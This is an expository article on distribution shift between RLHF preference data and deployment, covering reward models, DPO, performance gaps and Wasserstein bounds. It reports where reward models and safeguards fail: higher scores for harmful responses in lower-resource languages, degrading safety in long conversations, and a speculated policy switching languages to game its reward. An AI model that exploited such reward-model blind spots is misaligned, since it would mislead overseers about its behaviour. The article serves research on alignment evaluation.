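# Distribution shift between preference data and deployment, and Wasserstein bounds on the performance gap

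## Feedback contexts, deployment contexts and the performance gap

Companies train language-model assistants partly on human judgement. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer, and training pushes the system towards answers like those. The requests used in training never quite match the ones users send to the finished product. Statisticians call this mismatch distribution shift. It means a system can do well on the cases its developers checked but worse on the cases its users bring.

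Researchers have tried to bound the loss in performance. One approach uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution of cases into another. Any such bound depends on how performance is measured, and researchers measure it in several ways. A context, written x, is everything the system has before it answers: the prompt, the earlier conversation and any instructions. A response, written y, is its answer.

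### Preference data and the reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against that reward model.

Each record of preference data contains a context, two responses and a human choice between them. Labellers often rate how strongly they prefer one response on a five- or eight-point scale, though developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. The winning response may be wrong, and if both responses are wrong, the choice records only which one the labeller found less bad.

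InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the team hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings for 33,000 training prompts. The contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so one ranking of nine yielded 36 pairwise comparisons. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

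The reward model turns these choices into a score r(x, y) for any response in any context. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a hidden positive strength and sets the chance that one response wins equal to its share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, and dividing top and bottom by the winner's term, gives

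P(y₁ beats y₂ in context x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scored response 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Developers do this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the data. This loss is 0.13 for a pair in which the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on training.

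The formula depends only on score differences within a single context. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) therefore states that two reward functions produce identical preferences if they differ only by a term that depends on the context. If we added 5 to every score in one context and subtracted 3 from every score in another, no number of comparisons would reveal the change. This matters whenever we talk about the "error" of a reward model.

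### From reward model to policy

A policy π(y | x) is the language model regarded as a rule that gives each possible response a probability in each context. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the average score of its responses, less a penalty for straying from the model it started as:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here π₀ is the starting model, or reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the new policy and its probability under π₀. The penalty is meant to limit distribution shift, since a policy far from π₀ produces kinds of responses for which the reward model had no feedback.

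The exact solution to this objective is a policy that multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales by a factor Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Errors in the score therefore affect a response's odds exponentially. With β at 0.1, scoring a response 0.1 too high multiplies its odds against a correctly scored rival by 2.7, and scoring it 0.9 too high multiplies them by about 8,100.

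Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the solution round, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the context, so it cancels when this expression is substituted into the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can then minimise the resulting loss directly on the preference pairs, without reinforcement learning or sampling new responses. DPO still fits a reward function, but represents it within the policy. Whether the fit carries over to unfamiliar contexts is as open a question for DPO as for the older method.

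### The feedback distribution and the deployment distribution

Let S, the feedback distribution, be the distribution of contexts and responses on which people gave their preferences. Each sample from S is a context sent for labelling, followed by a response from whichever model was writing the answers at the time. Let T, the deployment distribution, be the distribution of contexts that users bring to the system and responses from the policy then running. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) defines both distributions this way, as a distribution of prompts multiplied by a policy, and allows the policy behind S to be a mixture of several models.

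InstructGPT shows how S and T differ in an ordinary project. Most of its prompts came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try out models. The team removed near-duplicates, capped each user at 200 prompts, and left out traffic from customers who had built the models into working products. Over 96% of the dataset was in English. The responses that labellers compared came mostly from models with only supervised training, but the final InstructGPT models had also been trained with reinforcement learning. So the contexts and responses in a product running on InstructGPT would have differed from those in S.

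Some shift between feedback and deployment contexts is unavoidable. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines context coverage as the share of possible contexts that have received feedback and describes it as extremely small in practice, so a reward model must extrapolate almost everywhere. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) considers the resulting problem more severe for the reward model than for the policy, because retraining can sometimes repair a policy if its reward model is intact.

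S and T do not specify who does the judging. InstructGPT's labellers were not the people who wrote the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups could interpret a prompt differently. Lambert lists it as an open question whether preferences collected from professionals at work transfer to the eventual users. A change in what people prefer is a separate kind of shift that can occur even when S and T are identical.

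### Three gaps

"Performance gap" can stand for any of three subtractions. Write R(x, y) for the true reward, the score that would reproduce human preferences exactly.

The error gap is the reward model's average error on T minus its average error on S. The simplest measure of error is the absolute difference between r(x, y) and R(x, y), with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Tang and colleagues use the same scale but take the signed difference, and they note that the squared error they build from it can't be observed directly from pairwise labels. This is because nobody has access to R, and preferences determine the reward only up to an additive constant in each context. To define the error, one has to fix this constant by convention, for instance by requiring r and R to agree on one reference response in each context.

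*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) measures error as disagreement with preferences, averaging σ(r(x, worse response) − r(x, better response)). The formula uses only reward differences within a context, so a constant added to every reward in that context cancels out. But even a perfect reward model does not score zero. If r equals the true reward R and the better response leads by 1, the error is still 0.27. This error is therefore not interchangeable with one that compares r with R directly, and a bound on one does not automatically hold for the other.

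The value gap of a fixed policy is the average true reward of its responses over the contexts of S minus the same average over the contexts of T, and it doesn't involve the reward model. A positive value gap means that users get worse responses than the feedback contexts would suggest. The value gap depends more heavily than the error gap on the convention about constants, because adding the same context-dependent term to r and R leaves every error unchanged but can change the value gap to almost anything. The value gap is meaningful only where the true reward is comparable across contexts, as it might be if R were the probability that a response meets the user's need.

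The score gap is a test-set score minus the score that the same procedure would give in deployment. "Measured alignment" refers to the test-set score, so a developer reading an evaluation report faces the score gap. InstructGPT's main score was how often hired labellers preferred its outputs. The test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, but from customers who were absent from the training data. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. In a separate test, the reward model predicted the choices of labellers whose data had trained it 72.4% of the time and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Both accuracies are respectable, since the labellers agreed among themselves at a similar rate. These tests cover new customers and new labellers, but hardly any new kinds of context.

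When the score comes from a reward model, it may also differ from the policy's true value. Chaudhari and colleagues distinguish this true value, computed with the true reward R, from the estimate computed with the reward model r. RLHF aims to raise the true value, but in practice developers can verify only that the estimate has risen, and the estimate may be uninformative where the reward model is inaccurate. Tang and colleagues bound the difference between such an estimate and the true objective, and split it into a sampling error, a reward-shift error and an error from clipping the KL penalty. They draw their test prompts from the deployment distribution, so they include no term for test prompts drawn from elsewhere.

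Safety testing often has that problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares AdvBench and HarmBench, two public benchmarks of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. On measures of word use and sentence meaning, the benchmarks are at a distance of 0.014 to 0.020 from the real queries and 0.014 to 0.022 from each other. Finding no harmful responses on such a benchmark implies nothing about deployment without a further assumption linking the two. The comparison is limited, as the paper acknowledges, because a benchmark could be far from ordinary traffic and still resemble the requests of real attackers.

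*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) accepts that large companies already monitor deployment directly, through clicks, retention and A/B tests (trials that give two groups of users different versions). It argues that these metrics show whether a product meets its owner's goals, but do not validate alignment claims based on benchmarks. That seems right, at least for the usual metrics. However, a deployer who sampled real conversations and had people judge them would estimate the missing half of the score gap.

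Leike and colleagues also use the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward model and the reward that an agent's behaviour appears to maximise. This gap comes from imperfect training of the policy and can exist without distribution shift.

### A running example

Suppose that contexts fall into two kinds, a common kind and a rare kind. Everyday writing requests and questions about drug overdoses would do as an illustration. Two contexts of different kinds lie at distance 1 from each other, and two of the same kind at distance 0. The reward model's absolute error is 0.1 on the common kind and 0.9 on the rare kind, whichever response it scores. The rare kind makes up 0.1% of S and 2% of T. The average errors are then

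on S: 0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.1008
on T: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116

and the error gap is 0.0152. The same figure comes from multiplying the probability that changes kind, 0.019, by the difference in error between the kinds, 0.8. In a dataset the size of InstructGPT's, the rare kind would supply about 33 prompts. It accounts for less than 1% of the average error on S and for about 16% of it on T. The distance of 1 plays no part in these averages, though a transport bound needs it.

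The example determines the error gap but not the other two. Scores for a fixed policy can show how far the gaps can diverge. Suppose its responses on the common kind have a true reward of 0.8 and a learned score of 0.9, while those on the rare kind have a true reward of 0.05 and a learned score of 0.95. The errors are still 0.1 and 0.9, and both are overestimates. Suppose also that the test set is drawn from S and is large enough for sampling error to be negligible.

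| Quantity | On S | On T | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model error | 0.1008 | 0.116 | error gap, T minus S: 0.0152 |
| True value of the policy | 0.79925 | 0.785 | value gap, S minus T: 0.01425 |
| Score from the reward model | 0.90005 | 0.901 | score gap, S minus T: −0.00095 |

The policy serves its users worse in deployment, but its score rises slightly. When every error is an overestimate, the score gap equals the value gap minus the error gap. Here the two nearly cancel, so a developer who tracked the score would see nothing wrong. If every error had been an underestimate, the score gap would have been the sum of the two.

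The test gives 0.900, but users receive 0.785, about 0.115 less. The reward model's error on the feedback distribution accounts for 0.1008 of this gap, and the change of contexts accounts for the remaining 0.01425.

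## Changes in prompts, responses and preferences, and what they cost

In the running example, the reward model's average error rises by 0.0152 between feedback and deployment, entirely because of a change in how often each kind of context occurs. The system's responses to the same contexts can also change, and so can people's preferences between responses. Researchers have measured how much all three changes hurt performance, though much more thoroughly for contexts than for preferences.

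### Which factor changes

If c is the labeller's choice between responses y₁ and y₂ in context x, the probability of a preference record is a product of three factors:

P(x, y₁, y₂, c) = p(x) × μ(y₁, y₂ | x) × q(c | x, y₁, y₂).

Here p is how often the context occurs, μ is how likely this pair of responses is in that context, and q is how likely people are to make this choice. Prompt shift is a change in p, response shift is a change in μ, and preference shift is a change in q. In deployment there is usually one response and nobody records a choice, but the same factors exist. The policy replaces μ, and q describes what users would choose if asked.

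The distributions S and T cover contexts and responses only, so the error gap splits into two parts. Let e_S(x) be the reward model's average error in context x over the responses found in S, and e_T(x) the same average over the responses found in T. Then

error gap = Σₓ (p_T(x) − p_S(x)) e_S(x) + Σₓ p_T(x) (e_T(x) − e_S(x)).

The first sum is the part of the performance gap due to prompt shift, and the second is the part due to response shift. This split isn't unique. We could instead use e_T in the first sum and p_S in the second, and the two versions give different values when prompts and responses change together.

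In the running example, the second sum is zero because the reward model's error doesn't depend on the response. Suppose instead that further training changes the policy's responses so that the error for the common kind of context rises from 0.1 to 0.15. The second sum is then 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049, more than three times what the prompt shift adds.

Preference shift changes the true reward. If R becomes R′, the absolute error on any response changes by at most |R′ − R|. Suppose the labellers would give the policy's response a true reward of 0.8, but one in ten users with a common request would give it 0.6. The learned score is 0.9, so the error for those users is 0.3 instead of 0.1. This adds 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0196 to the average error in deployment. No distance between S and T can measure this increase, since neither distribution contains preferences.

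### Cases that are hard to classify

A translated question is a different text, so by these definitions translation causes prompt shift. Tamil speakers' preferences among answers to a Tamil question are part of q at that context, so q need not have changed. Those preferences are hard to measure because researchers who translate an English benchmark usually keep the English choices, which assumes that a good answer in one language is a good answer in the other.

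In a conversation of fifty exchanges, the context for the last answer includes the system's previous 49 answers. Changing the policy therefore changes the contexts it later receives, so response shift early in the conversation becomes prompt shift later. The formula above is still mathematically correct, but its first sum no longer isolates changes that came from users.

Whether a new group of users causes prompt shift or preference shift depends on what the context includes about them. If nurses and patients send identical questions and the system has no other information about them, a larger share of nurses changes q, which is preference shift. If an instruction states that the user is a nurse, the contexts differ and the same change is prompt shift. Developers can detect prompt shift from usage logs, but they need new human judgements to detect preference shift.

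A dangerous request worded like a harmless one is also a different context if something in the context distinguishes the two, but a method that compares wording would find almost no shift. Sometimes the distinguishing information is outside the context, for example in an earlier conversation that the system can't see. Two users then present identical contexts but need different responses. When this happens, a rise in the number of dangerous cases is formally a preference shift, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

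### Losses across languages

Translation gives the clearest measurements of prompt shift because researchers can hold the content roughly fixed. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated about 2,900 English comparisons into 23 languages and measured the accuracy of some two dozen reward models, meaning the share of pairs in which the model favours the response that people chose. Language models prompted to act as judges lost 3% on average relative to English. Reward models with a trained scoring layer lost over 8%, as did the implicit reward models that DPO produces, and the worst of each lost over 13%. The models that did best in English generally did best in the other languages too, with a correlation of 0.92.

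Some losses are large even in well-resourced languages. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) applies a reward model learned in English to four other languages. The model's accuracy is 0.71 in English, 0.69 in French, 0.67 in German, 0.62 in Russian and 0.61 in Spanish, where guessing would give 0.5. Training on several languages helps. The best model in *mR3* (2025) has 14 billion parameters and was trained on multilingual data. It averages 85% on a set of mostly multilingual benchmarks, about 4 points above a multilingual reward model more than three times its size.

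Part of any such loss may come from the translation rather than the language. Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate, had people check the output and removed faulty items, and found that reward models did better on better translations. Translation can also make the loss look smaller. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models the same test items translated by people and by a language model. In all 23 comparisons, the models were more accurate on the language model's translations. On one Tamil reading test, the loss relative to English was 15.3 points with human translations and 6.2 with machine translations. A developer who builds a multilingual test by machine translation may therefore see less than half of the loss.

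Du and colleagues tested models that return a probability for each option in a decision, such as whether to block a request, rather than reward models. Software acts on these probabilities directly. Accuracy was lower than in English in all 13 other languages, by between 1.6 points in Malay and 7.8 in Tamil, but the models' confidence fell only about half as much. At the same confidence threshold, accepted answers were 95% accurate in English and 90% accurate in Tamil, so their error rate doubled.

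Reward models can also score responses higher in some languages than in others, which ranking accuracy doesn't reveal. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) scored the same requests and responses in 23 languages, using four reward models and four language models acting as judges. Languages with less training data received higher scores. On safety questions, one reward model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly, but with a single cut-off for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For example, one test question was why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse of the two responses accepted the premise. That response scored −4.51 in English, below the cut-off, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

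Zhou and colleagues describe their data from M-RewardBench as professional human translations, which conflicts with Gureja and colleagues' account of it. Differences in translation quality could therefore explain some of the score differences, though probably not a pattern that follows the amount of training data so closely (a rank correlation of −0.81 for the reward models).

A reward model can rank well and still have this fault because Bradley-Terry training ignores any constant added to all the scores in a context. Training therefore does not fix the level of Ukrainian scores relative to English ones. A policy trained with the KL penalty is unaffected by an offset that applies to every response in a context, because the factor Z(x) removes it. The offset does harm when scores are compared across contexts, as when a filter applies one threshold to all of them. It also distorts average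 test scores. If more users write in languages with little training data, the average score can rise while accuracy falls, much as the score rose in the running example while responses got worse. Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy might also learn to switch languages to get a higher score. They did not test this possibility, which would require the offset to differ between responses to the same prompt.

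### Long contexts, and the case of ChatGPT

Reward models also become less accurate as contexts grow. *LongRM* (2025) reports tests on questions about a single document and on long synthetic reasoning problems. With contexts of only 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), every model scored below 50%, which is no better than guessing. None recovered consistently at greater lengths, up to 128,000 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the larger models, scored 0% on the longest reasoning problems, much worse than guessing, so it must have been failing systematically at that length.

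*MemoryRewardBench* (2026) reports better results. Most of its reward models stay above 50% with contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, on tasks that include understanding conversations with many turns. But 50% is only chance level for a choice between two responses, and when the test also swapped the order of the responses, only two models stayed above it at most lengths. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so they don't establish a particular length at which reward models fail. Fifty messages of 200 tokens each would total 10,000 tokens, well within the range where LongRM found failures.

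In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. It states that the deployed model's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might eventually give an answer that violates its safeguards.

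This is consistent with prompt shift, with training covering short conversations well and long ones less well. But OpenAI did not publish how many long conversations its feedback data contained, so outsiders can't tell whether the cause was a lack of feedback on long contexts or the model's general weakness in using them.

OpenAI has since reported improvements in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which describes a new test set of long conversations, based on real situations and selected because the model was likely to fail on them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable on this set. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a random sample the size of InstructGPT's training set would contain about 17 such messages, and fewer from late in a long conversation.

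OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a further gain in May 2026 for long single conversations, with safe responses improving by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The post gives no starting rates, so the remaining failure rate is unknown. All these figures come from OpenAI's own tests on deliberately difficult cases, and it cautions in the October post that such error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

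The May update also deals with requests that look harmless without their history. OpenAI trained a model to write short notes, called safety summaries, about earlier conversations that raised a serious concern, and ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations. The summaries add the missing history to the context, so two requests that used to be indistinguishable now have different contexts. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

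### New subjects, and the evidence that RLHF generalises

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues reported that RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning to inputs unlike the training data. LeVine and colleagues' study and the GENIES testbed, both from the same year, were early attempts to test reward models outside their training distribution. All of this work used models that are now several generations old.

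A more recent comparison supports the 2023 finding in one setting and limits it in others. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, to summarise informal Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. They used supervised fine-tuning and five methods of preference training, including PPO and GRPO, which both use reinforcement learning against a reward model. The win rate is how often GPT-5-nano, another language model, preferred a model's summary to the reference summary. The results below are for Llama trained only on Reddit data.

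| Training | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.97% | 15.96% | 29.01 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.57% | 36.07% | 23.50 |
| DPO | 89.87% | 58.09% | 31.78 |
| PPO | 44.30% | 59.69% | −15.39 |
| GRPO | 62.57% | 58.78% | 3.79 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the gaps that DPO and similar methods specialise too much in the subject they train on, whereas GRPO does not. The results on news articles suggest a different reading. DPO, PPO and GRPO score within two points of one another on news, and more than 20 points above supervised fine-tuning. DPO has the largest gap of the three mainly because it did so well on Reddit posts. A user who wanted news summaries would have had little reason to prefer one of the three over another, but good reason to prefer any of them to the supervised model, so the 2023 claim holds up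 on this test.

The base model had a gap of 29 points before any training, perhaps because the reference summaries for news articles are harder to beat. Most of DPO's gap could therefore reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a failure to generalise. For OLMo, however, training did create the gap. Its base model had a gap of only 2.64 points, but after supervised training on news and then DPO on Reddit preferences, it won 91% of the time on Reddit posts and had a gap of 30.60.

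The advantage of RLHF did not extend to safety. Karouzos and colleagues trained models on preferences about cybercrime, tested them on requests involving violence, and measured the share of responses that an automated moderation system did not flag. Supervised training on cybercrime left this share at 39–42% on violent requests. GRPO, with a reward model trained on cybercrime, reached 43.90% on cybercrime and 39.50% on violence. The 4.4-point gap is small only because the model performed poorly on both.

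When models were trained to answer practical questions on an engineering forum and tested on a cooking forum, the gaps were close to zero for nearly every method. The two forums share a format, and general helpfulness seems to transfer between them more easily than summary style does. The judge may also have missed some of the loss, which depends on preferences as much as on prompts.

### Response shift and the value of benchmark scores

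Response shift is hard to observe by itself, because training a policy against a reward model both changes the responses and exploits the reward model's errors. The closest measurements come from studies of whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how useful it will be. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this in two ways in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark contains 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four.

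In the first test, a fixed language model generated 16 responses to each problem in a set covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other areas. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. The quality of the selected responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores. This procedure, known as best-of-N sampling, does not change the language model, so every response comes from the model the developers started with.

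In the second test, the team used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. The benchmark identified the poor reward models, but above a moderate score it no longer predicted policy quality. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model had learned from a different set of prompts from those used in PPO training, and dropped most when the reward model and the policy had different base models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models then failed to improve the policy at all.

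The mismatch in prompts is prompt shift, probably mixed with response shift, since the two sets of preference data also contained different responses. The mismatch in base models is harder to interpret. It might mean that a reward model scores responses most accurately when they resemble its own base model's outputs, but Malik and colleagues did not vary the responses separately. Their finding does show that a benchmark score alone is not enough to choose a reward model for PPO, and they recommend copying the training recipe of a good reward model instead of using the finished model.

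*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why a reward model's benchmark accuracy may be misleading if the benchmark's prompts and responses differ much from those in RLHF. Accuracy depends on the prompts and the distribution of response pairs used to measure it, and during RLHF the reward model scores only the training prompts and the current policy's responses to them. A developer could avoid the problem by sampling responses from the policy as it trains and having people compare them, but would have to do this again as the policy changed.

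*R-Align* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. It reports that verdict accuracy only weakly predicts RLHF results. A score that also accounts for the reasoning predicts them much better, with a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark. A reward model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as a preference for longer answers that happens to work on the benchmark. When the policy starts to produce long answers that are wrong, that preference leads to wrong verdicts.

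Malik and colleagues evaluated the trained policies on standard tests rather than by user satisfaction. Even a perfect correlation with such tests would not show how well a reward model performs on the contexts of a particular deployment.

### What is known about preference shift

A clean measurement of preference shift would keep the contexts and responses the same and change only the people who judge them. InstructGPT's test with new labellers comes close, and the reward model lost only 2.8 points of accuracy in it. But the new and original labellers were all contractors for the same company, so the test covers a small change in who is judging.

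Karouzos and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their cooking experiment, though with language models as judges. Some models trained on the engineering forum answered cooking questions like engineers, treating roast turkey as a problem of heat and fat. The ordinary judge rated these answers as helpful. The researchers then instructed a second judge to penalise answers that did not suit a community of cooks. On the same questions and answers, the win rate of the DPO model trained on engineering fell from 61.45% to 57.62%. A supervised model trained on answers from the cooking forum lost a similar amount, so the fall can't be due only to training on the wrong forum. A change in the standard of judgement alone can therefore lower the win rate by about 4 points.

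Judges within a single group may also disagree. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, the clinicians agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time. If labellers and users are each divided in this way, overall preferences can shift when the share of people holding each view changes, even if no individual changes their mind.

Benchmarks seem to predict reward models' performance in use poorly where preferences vary from person to person. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how reward models rank on benchmarks with how their results rank in use. For the new benchmark, designed around individual preferences, the rank correlation is 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for PPO. For personalised versions of two older datasets, it is between 0.03 and 0.14. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.87 from Malik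 and colleagues, which is a different kind of correlation on different tasks. Together, though, the results suggest that it is much harder to predict which reward model will satisfy individual users than which will pick correct answers.

None of these studies trained a reward model on one population and measured the loss on a substantially different one while holding the prompts and responses constant. We therefore have no good empirical figure to compare with the 0.0196 in the extended example. The true figure for a product that moves into a new country or profession could be much smaller or much larger.

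### Context confusion

Similar wording can also hide a difference between contexts. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on advice that was appropriate in its own context and found that the models repeated it in contexts where it was inappropriate. One training question asks whether a wildlife survey should filter out background signals before storing its recordings. The answer recommends keeping the raw sound, since faint calls may be identifiable later. The matching test question asks whether a smart-home service should obtain consent before keeping background signals from people's homes. Llama-3-8B recommended asking for consent before this training, but afterwards it recommended keeping the raw recordings, partly because the noise can reveal when people are at home.

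The researchers built three pairs of datasets in this way. Each pair had a training set of about 1,000 questions and answers and a test set of 1,000 questions.

- For privacy, the training data recommended keeping or sharing research data and open-source code, and the test questions concerned personal data.
- For gender equality, the training data covered selection by sex in animal breeding, and the test questions concerned the treatment of people, for example in the workplace.
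- For physical safety, the training data described dangerous acts where they naturally occur, such as punches in a boxing match or animals leaping from cliffs. The test questions asked what people should do in risky situations.

OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the training examples. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, removed any that it classified as misaligned, generally under 1%, and later scored the responses to the test questions for misalignment from 0 to 100. The researchers counted responses scoring 70 or more as misaligned. They fine-tuned two Qwen and two Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

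| Test questions | Models | Misaligned before training | Misaligned after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | All four | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | All four | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety | Qwen | 6.3–6.9% | 17.0–18.3% |
| Physical safety | Llama | 20.9–25.8% | 27.2–31.4% |

The damage was mostly confined to the matching subject. Training on animal breeding barely changed the answers about privacy, and no model exceeded 2% on a general test for misalignment. A developer who ran only general safety tests would probably have missed the problem, and inspecting the training data would not have revealed it, because each example was acceptable.

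Shared vocabulary explains part of the effect. When the researchers reworded the privacy questions to share as few words as possible with the originals, misalignment fell but stayed well above its level before training. Adding general safety data to the training set did not reliably help, even with four safety examples for every original one. By contrast, adding 50 good answers to privacy questions brought misalignment on privacy back to its starting level, and 25 examples were enough for gender equality. The remedy needs few examples once the contexts at risk are known, but finding them in advance is difficult.

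Bakman and colleagues explain these results by how the models represent questions internally. At every layer, a language model represents each question as a vector, a long list of numbers. Before fine-tuning, the vectors for test questions were almost as similar to those for training questions as the training vectors were to one another. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. If training changes W by ΔW, the output changes by hΔW, so questions with similar h undergo similar changes. Training therefore shifts the outputs for privacy questions in much the same direction as those for research questions, and the behaviour learned for one appears in the other.

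To test this account, the team measured the average change that training had made to the vectors of the training questions, and added it to the vectors of the test questions in the original, untrained model. This made the model give misaligned answers much more often than adding a random vector did. They also trained new models while subtracting the average vector of the test questions from the vectors of the training questions, which made the two sets less similar. Misalignment fell substantially in most settings, but the models also learned their training answers less well, with an average loss of 1.32 compared with 0.94 in normal training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from weaker learning rather than from separating the two kinds of question.

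The experiment is limited as evidence about preference data because it used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward model and no comparisons between responses. The test questions also deliberately mirror the training questions, so the misalignment rates are weak evidence about ordinary traffic, where such close matches may be rare. One result comes from Dolly, a public collection of instructions and answers that the researchers did not write. They found 391 examples in it about which of several options to choose or avoid, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on these made models more likely to give unfair answers about which job applicants to avoid. Training on 391 random examples from Dolly had a smaller effect.

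A reward model built on the same kind of language model would start from similar internal representations, so it could plausibly make the same mistake, although Bakman and colleagues did not test one. These representations also affect measurements of distribution shift, because researchers often use them to calculate how far apart two texts are. By that measure, the wildlife survey and the smart home would be close together, even though the right advice for one is wrong for the other.

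## The Wasserstein distance and the basic bound

To bound the performance gap, we need a measure of how far apart the feedback and deployment distributions are. The Wasserstein distance builds on a distance d(x, x′) between individual contexts x and x′. This could be the number of words that differ, or the distance between the vectors a language model uses to represent the two texts. For now, any d works if it is the same in both directions and a detour through a third context is never shorter than the direct route.

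### Couplings and the cheapest plan

In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume with the least effort. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, explain that Monge's problem can be impossible to solve because all the sand at one point must go to a single destination. If S put all its probability on one context and T split it evenly between two, Monge's version would offer no way to turn S into T. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich removed the restriction by allowing the mass at one point to be divided among several destinations.

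Mathematicians call such a plan a coupling. It assigns to each pair of contexts an amount γ(x, x′), the probability that moves from x to x′. The amounts leaving x, including whatever stays where it is, must add up to S(x), and the amounts arriving at x′ must add up to T(x′). The cost of the plan is the average distance moved, and the Wasserstein distance W1 is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W1(S, T) = minimum over couplings γ of Σ γ(x, x′) d(x, x′).

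Take conversations of three lengths, short, medium and long, at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line. In S their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and in T they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. One possible coupling is this:

| From S | To short | To medium | To long | Total in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Long | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total in T | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |

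Only two entries involve movement, so the average distance moved is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.7. A plan that spread the mass from every starting point in the proportions of T would move it an average distance of 1.22.

To check that 0.7 is the minimum, we can use Chewi and colleagues' proof that, for points on a line, W1 equals the area between the two cumulative distributions. The share of conversations that are short is 0.6 in S and 0.3 in T, a difference of 0.3 over a stretch of length 1. The share that are short or medium is 0.9 in S and 0.7 in T, a difference of 0.2 over a stretch of length 2. The area is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7, so no plan gives a smaller value.

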